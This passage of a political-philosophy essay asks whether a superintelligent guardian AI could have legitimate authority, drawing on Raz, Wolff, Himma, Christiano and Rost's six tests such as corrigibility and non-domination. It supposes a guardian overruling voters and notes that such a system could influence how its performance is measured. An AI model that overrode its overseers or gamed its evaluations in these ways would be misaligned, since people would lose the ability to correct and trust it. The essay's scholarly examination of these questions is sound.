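If justice already requires the programmer to obey the guardian, its defenders should explain why, and appealing to consent doesn't help them do that. If justice requires only that she keep other people safe from her models, she could instead agree to an outside audit, or to a treaty between her country and its neighbors. Joe's case is persuasive partly because he has no such options, since only one attendant is in charge and people are bleeding around him.

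Estlund answers a related objection by imagining a passenger who refuses to treat someone's car as the owner asks. Her refusal may be rude enough to be wrong even if the owner has no authority over her yet, so someone can have a duty to accept authority without already having a duty to obey. This is a fair reply to the first half of Frank's dilemma, but it doesn't show that the programmer has to accept the guardian when an audit would be enough.

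### Being able to see that one is an equal

All of this assumes that the guardian is just. If justice is only about who gets what, a guardian could be just without giving anyone a vote. It would need to spread burdens fairly, protect everyone equally well and keep to its mandate.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions have authority when they treat people as equals publicly, meaning in a way people can see for themselves. People disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to favor arrangements that suit people like them. If one group imposes its own idea of justice, everyone else has good reason to suspect that it is serving itself, even if it is right. An equal vote lets everyone see that they have the same say in settling the disagreement. Someone who then disobeys the result because she thinks she knows better is treating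 her fellow citizens as inferiors.

This explains why people who lose a vote should comply, which consent theory could not do. It also limits what a majority may decide. Christiano thinks a democracy loses its authority when it takes away some people's votes or basic freedoms, and that its authority is weaker over a minority that always loses.

Waldron, who has his own version of the natural duty, says most people think an institution that distributes political power is just only if it settles disagreements by some form of voting among everyone under it. Lazar also asks for democratic authorization, but Christiano and Waldron treat equal political power as part of justice itself. On their view, a guardian that ruled without giving people equal power wouldn't fully meet the condition in Rawls's duty that the institution be just.

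A guardian could do a lot to show people that it was treating them fairly by publishing its rules and letting independent auditors check how it applied them. The programmer could then see that it treated her like other developers, but the major powers would still have decided what counted as fair treatment. The amendment rule makes this inequality especially clear, because one major power can outvote most of the world's countries.

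The guardian's defenders could reply that its task isn't controversial. Hardly anyone thinks people should be free to release a plague, so nobody needs a vote on whether to prevent it. That is a good answer for stopping attacks, but it is much less convincing for the limit on training runs or the inspections, because people can reasonably disagree about how much freedom to give up for a little more safety.

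They could also say that Rawls requires an institution to be only as just as it is reasonable to expect. In the first months of an emergency, that might not include holding a world election. After thirty years, it would be hard to believe that an election was still too much to expect, especially if the guardian could count eight billion votes within hours. Under the second part of Rawls's duty, people would then have to help establish a more just arrangement if they could do so without much sacrifice. A guardian that blocked every such attempt would be preventing people from fulfilling the same natural duty it used to claim their support.

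Suppose the founders gave in and let the world vote on the guardian's rules, with protections for basic rights. If the programmer lost a fair vote on the limit, Christiano's argument would give her a reason to stop her harmless run, since the other voters had as much right as she did to set the safety margin. But the same voters might later raise the limit to a level the guardian knew was dangerous. Democratic control would let them, and a guardian that overruled them would be claiming authority because it knew better. Estlund's theory might even favor the guardian here. Hall argues that if normative consent worked at all, it would bind people to epistemic procedures, which they value for reaching correct answers, rather than to democratic ones.

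## Does a guardian AI's better judgement give people a duty to obey it?

A guardian AI that overruled the world's voters because they had set a dangerous limit on training runs would be relying on the argument that people should submit to those who know more than they do. Wolff's *In defence of anarchism* traces this argument to Plato. Human rulers have seldom known much more than their subjects, but a superintelligence might. On Wolff's view, its greater knowledge would make no difference to whether anyone had a duty to obey it.

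### The duty to decide for oneself

Wolff starts from the claim that people are responsible for their actions. Because they can reason about their choices, they have a continuing duty to work out what they ought to do, which can mean gathering facts, predicting results and examining their own motives. A person who does this is autonomous. She may take advice, but only after judging for herself that it is good. Wolff compares her to a mathematician who accepts a colleague's theorem after following the proof, and contrasts her with someone who takes an explorer's word about a distant country.

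Wolff defines obeying as doing what someone says because he says it, and holds that an autonomous person never does that. On a sinking ship, such a person may follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and confusion could cost lives. She would do the same if people happened to be following a passenger's orders, so she isn't recognizing the captain's authority. Likewise, the programmer could stop her training run when the guardian told her to and stay autonomous, as long as she stopped because she had decided for herself that it was best, and not only because of the order.

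Wolff's exception for direct democracies with unanimous laws follows from this, because their members obey only laws they have chosen. Members with different interests might all agree to a system of arbitration, for example, and one who then lost a case would have to accept the result because he had voted for the system. Wolff thinks this can work for a while in groups with a strong shared ideal, such as some Israeli kibbutzim. He also proposed, "a good deal more than half in earnest", that Americans vote on laws every week through machines attached to their televisions. But those laws would pass by majority vote, and he thinks that people who obey a law they voted against have lost their autonomy. A guardian would fit his exception only if everyone, including the programmer, voted for it.

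### Promises and doctors

Critics, including Simmons, object that this reasoning would also rule out promises. Someone who promises to meet a friend has to turn up even if she later decides she would do better to stay at home. Ward, in *Never Trust a Wolff?*, answers that someone who promises to meet a friend knows what she is promising, whereas a promise to obey a state is a "wild card", because the state can change its laws afterwards. On Ward's reading, Wolff thinks a promise to obey the state is void from the start.

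Wolff actually says that a promise to accept majority decisions creates an obligation, and that the state would then have a right to command the people who made it. He objects that they would have given up their autonomy, which he calls voluntary slavery. So authority is possible, and Wolff has to show that people should never give up their autonomy to create it. Ward's distinction helps him with states but less with a guardian AI, because a promise to obey the AI only about dangerous viruses would leave much less open than a promise to obey every future law.

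Wolff also admits that it can be reasonable to give up some autonomy. He follows whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, though he wouldn't take her legal advice. Yet he thinks American citizens have an obligation to learn enough science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy, which was already a lot to ask in 1970. If only a superintelligence can estimate how dangerous a training run is, no amount of study will let the programmer reach her own conclusion, and it would be reasonable for her to defer to the guardian as Wolff defers to his doctor. But a patient who ignores her doctor is usually foolish rather than in breach of a duty, so this doesn't yet give the programmer a duty to obey.

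### Raz's reply

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks deferring can be a duty. Hershovitz (2003) explains in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's main test is whether a person would better act on the reasons she already has by following someone's orders than by working out what to do herself. If so, the orders normally have authority over her. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.

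In one of Hershovitz's examples, Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine, so his doctor, Eboo, has authority over him about which medicine to take. Dave is also a doctor, so his mother has no authority over him when she recommends folk remedies. But Eboo might have authority over Dave too, because Dave may be too upset about his own illness to think clearly. The programmer could be like Dave, since she probably knows her model better than anyone but also badly wants to train it.

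This kind of authority varies with the person and the subject, and Raz thinks that even reasonably just governments claim more of it than they have. Gur (2024) says in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Raz could count as a moderate anarchist of Simmons's a posteriori kind, since Raz doubts that anyone has a general duty to obey the law.

Raz also thinks that an authority should base its orders mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it commands. The programmer has a strong reason not to endanger anyone, but hardly any reason to protect the founding powers' lead in AI. An order meant to protect that lead would fail this requirement, however intelligent the guardian was.

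A legitimate order is supposed to replace some of a person's own reasons, which Raz calls pre-emption. In another of Hershovitz's examples, a mother tells her son Patrick to wash the dishes, and she doesn't want him to weigh her order against a game of tennis. He may still think about tennis, provided he doesn't act on it. Raz compares this to a court's judgment, which settles a dispute so that neither side can reopen it. However, a clearly mistaken order may not bind anyone.

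### Warnings about viruses

An example with invented numbers shows why someone might let an order replace her own judgment. A laboratory has 1,000 virus samples, of which 100 could start an epidemic. Its staff judge 90 percent of the samples correctly, so they would miss 10 dangerous ones and wrongly reject 90 harmless ones. The guardian AI judges 99 percent correctly, so it misses one dangerous sample and orders the laboratory not to work on 108 others, 99 of them dangerous and nine harmless.

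The staff might decide to follow these orders except when they feel sure that a sample is safe. If their mistakes are unrelated to the guardian's, they will think that about 18 of the 108 are safe, and they will be right about eight of those and wrong about ten. Overruling the guardian would let them study eight more harmless viruses, but they would also work carelessly with ten that could start an epidemic, so they would do much better to obey every time.

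This means obeying even about the nine harmless samples, because nobody in the laboratory can tell which they are. Raz's account can therefore explain how an order can bind people when what it forbids is harmless, which was hard to explain by necessity. The order stops binding them if they learn something the guardian missed. If a technician has already killed the virus in one sample with heat, the staff don't have to treat that sample as dangerous.

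### When deciding matters more than being right

Raz adds a second condition, which Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, calls the independence condition. An authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better for people to get the right answer than to decide for themselves. In Placani's example, a yacht club bans inflatable slides from its marina, and a member who doesn't care about slides loses nothing important by letting the board decide. Deciding for oneself matters more with careers and friendships. Raz thinks a government would have no right to choose people's careers, even though it might choose better for some of them than they would for themselves.

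The virus warnings easily meet this condition, because hardly anyone thinks it important that laboratories judge epidemics for themselves. But people might reasonably want to decide for themselves whether to keep the guardian, or how much freedom to give up for a little more safety, even if the guardian would choose better. Placani points out that sometimes there may be no common scale for comparing the value of deciding with the value of being right. If so, nobody can say whether the condition is met.

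Gur argues that even if Raz is right, he hasn't removed the conflict that Wolff describes, because one part of a person's autonomy still gives way to another. The laboratory's staff stop acting on their own opinion of each sample so that they can achieve a goal they chose themselves, studying viruses without killing anyone. That seems a fair exchange for them, but it would be a worse one for people who had to give up any say in who governs them.

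### Advice and commands

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, imagines an adviser who is never wrong about morality and only tells people to do what morality already requires. People have to do what the adviser says, but they would have had to do it even without being told. Himma concludes that even perfect judgement creates no duty to obey.

A follower of Raz could answer that the example leaves out the hard cases. The guardian in the laboratory is sometimes wrong, and the staff still shouldn't touch the nine harmless samples. This is a good reply, but it may not show that the staff owe the guardian obedience. People should leave a building when the smoke alarm goes off, even if someone has only burned the toast, and nobody thinks the alarm has authority over them. The staff have a duty not to take serious risks with other people's lives, and they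 can learn from a reliable warning when they would be taking one. They would have the same duty if the warning came from an equally reliable test kit.

Some orders do more than warn people. A rule about which side of the road to drive on, for example, changes what they ought to do. Himma replies that driving on the wrong side is wrong because it endangers people who expect everyone to follow the rule, and that it matters very little who made the rule.

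He also thinks people can usually benefit from an expert's judgment by giving it great weight, without letting it replace their own. Many patients with serious illnesses, for example, check their doctors' advice against recent research. In *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Himma (2024) argued that nobody ever needs the special reasons that are supposed to make pre-emption work. The laboratory's staff could reach the right decision by weighing. If they knew all the figures, they would calculate that a sample they think safe but the guardian forbids still has a 55 percent chance of being dangerous, and they would leave it alone. But people who feel sure of themselves seldom do this calculation honestly. In the 2007 article, Himma accepts that someone might sensibly let an adviser's judgment replace her own if she knew that the adviser was infallible and sincere, or that she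 was hopeless at judging the matter herself. A guardian could come close to being infallible and sincere, but she would have to know this before she could sensibly let its judgment replace hers.

Even then, Himma doesn't think the adviser could punish people who ignored it. If a neighbor's child steals from you, he has wronged you, but the right to punish him normally belongs to his parents. Being wise isn't enough to give someone the right to enforce a duty. In a later book, *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) holds that only personal and rationally competent beings can issue authoritative orders, and only within a system that their subjects acquiesce to. On that view, a guardian AI might not be the kind of thing that can have authority, even if everyone would be wise to listen to it.

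David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost illustrates it with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and allowed it to inform a sentence but not determine it. Estlund's point would hold even if COMPAS had been much more accurate than the judges, though researchers found that it did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. Robert Dahl's case against rule by experts rests partly on the claim that no group of people has ever had enough knowledge and virtue. Rost notes that a superintelligence might have enough knowledge, so the case against such rule could no longer rely on the rulers' ignorance.

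Raz has a partial answer to Estlund, because he doesn't think expertise is enough either. The orders must also make people act better, and must concern matters people don't need to decide for themselves. Placani adds that Raz doesn't think even these two conditions are always enough. But each condition he accepts makes it harder for a guardian's defenders to derive a duty to obey from its better judgement alone.

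But the guardian doesn't need authority over anyone to stop an epidemic. On Huemer's principles, it could act on its own warning, as anyone else could.

### A wise government that never listens

Himma's other objection compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia enact exactly the laws that people have most reason to follow, but they despise the citizens as an inferior race and never listen to them. The citizens would overthrow them if they could. The officials of Consentia are elected, listen carefully and are no wiser than anyone else. Himma complains that Raz's test makes Coercia legitimate but doesn't settle whether Consentia is. He adds that the test puts no limit on what a government may regulate or how harshly, so it would not rule out executing people for parking in front of fire hydrants.

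He overstates the first complaint, since Raz's exception for careers and friendships is a limit on what governments may regulate. But the complaint about punishment seems right. Coercia would still be troubling if its officials were kind. A guardian AI needn't despise anyone, and many people might be fond of it, but it would be troubling in the same way if they had no say in its rules.

Hershovitz thinks a government that makes good decisions can still lack legitimacy because of how it makes them. A patient doesn't mind whether her doctor read all the research or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is right. But citizens do mind if their government decides things in secret or shuts some people out, even when it decides well. He also thinks a democratic government can be legitimate despite making worse decisions, because deciding together may matter more than deciding correctly.

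A follower of Raz could say that people have good reason to respect fair procedures, so obeying a democracy does help them do what they have reason to do. Hershovitz replies that this would make the test trivial, because any true theory of legitimacy would pass it. Raz himself doesn't argue this way. He grants that taking part in politics is valuable and can justify putting up with somewhat worse decisions, but he thinks a democracy's legitimacy depends on its making sound ones. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, sides with Hershovitz, arguing that sound results can't fully explain a democracy's authority.

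Hershovitz admits that a fair procedure could produce results so disastrous that people should no longer follow it. This supports the guardian's case for being obeyed if voters raise the limit on training runs to a level that would probably kill everyone. It supports that case much less if they choose a limit only slightly riskier than the guardian's, since Hershovitz, like Christiano, would then expect the voters to prevail.

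### Rost's six dimensions

Rost asks what would happen if a superintelligence did hold office. The system he examines has more safeguards than Neyman's watchman. A constitution limits it to tasks such as checking compliance with treaties, people can suspend or dissolve it, and it needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job. He assesses the arrangement on six dimensions and would reject it if it failed on any one of them.

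| Dimension | What Rost asks | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it meet the conditions for rightful authority, such as giving reasons that people can assess? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and penalize it? | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed |
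| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and control its power over them? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Could everything else carry on if it failed? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

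Rost calls a failure structural if it would remain however engineers built the system. The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. When an official has too much power, a legislature can rewrite the job or replace the official. But a superintelligence's power would come from its abilities, and rewriting its job wouldn't change those.

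Subsidiarity could fail because the guardian does its job well. Legislatures might keep giving a capable system more work, or retroactively approve something it did beyond its mandate in a crisis. The mandate's boundaries would also be vague, so a guardian that had stopped an engineered plague might take on natural epidemics next, and then hospitals. Rost thinks courts that could enforce the mandate might help. Resilience is a problem because everything would depend on a single system. Several systems that checked each other might reduce that risk.

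He also argues that the usual safeguards would fail together. Legislators can question a central bank's governor and appoint a new one even if the bank explains itself badly. With a superintelligence, each safeguard depends on the overseers being able to judge its work for themselves. This is awkward for anyone who bases a guardian's authority on its better judgment, because the further its judgment exceeds everyone else's, the harder it is for them to check.

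Rost considers the charge that he has rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something defined as smarter than any human. He first replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This reply isn't very convincing, because a framework can pass some existing institutions and fail others while still ruling out every AI smarter than humans. His second reply is better. He accepts that the framework has democratic commitments, and asks of each failure whether the fault lies with the AI system or with theories that assumed rulers and subjects think in roughly the same way. A different theory might therefore approve of a guardian, and Rost says such a theory might rely on something close to judging the guardian by its results.

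### Could results alone be enough?

Under Raz's test, people wouldn't have to understand the guardian's reasoning, just as a patient doesn't have to understand her doctor's. But Rost argues that they must be able to assess the guardian's track record for themselves. Placani explains that, for Raz, a person is justified in following an authority only if she can form a reliable belief that it is legitimate. Placani doubts that people often can. They may have good grounds for acting as if an authority were legitimate without having grounds to believe that it is.

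Testing the virus warnings would produce a usable record of the guardian's accuracy. An independent laboratory with strict containment could test 50 of the forbidden samples, chosen at random. On the invented figures, about four would be harmless. The laboratory could also test some samples the guardian had allowed. After a few years, a virologist who couldn't follow any of the guardian's reasoning would know roughly how often it was right.

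Most of the guardian's work is harder to check. Nobody can test a warning about a training run by letting the run finish if the model might kill everyone. A long period without a catastrophe can also be weak evidence that the guardian is preventing them. If the chance of a catastrophe without a guardian were 1 percent a year, thirty years would pass safely about 74 percent of the time, so thirty safe years would be only about 1.35 times as likely with a perfect guardian as with none. If the chance were 10 percent a year, thirty safe years would happen by luck only about 4 percent of the time, and people could be fairly confident that something was preventing catastrophes. People therefore can't interpret the record without knowing how great the danger was, and the guardian might be the only one able to tell them.

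Rost adds that a superintelligence could anticipate how people will measure its performance and influence the measurements. It might also be the only one able to judge whether the measurements capture what people care about. This hardly matters for epidemics, because anyone can count the sick. It matters more for AI training, because people can't work out from the number of catastrophes how many harmless training runs they should give up for a small reduction in risk.

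Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. The guardian could enlarge those areas by publishing forecasts of how hundreds of small models will behave, which outside laboratories could check by training the models. If the forecasts were accurate, the programmer would have good reason to believe a warning about her own, larger model, although large models sometimes behave in ways that small ones don't. But suppose the guardian forecasts from her plans that her model is almost certainly harmless, then stops her anyway because the training run is over the limit. Its good judgment then gives her a reason to think she could safely continue, so its defenders would need some other argument, such as fairness to the developers who stopped, to show that she has a duty to obey.
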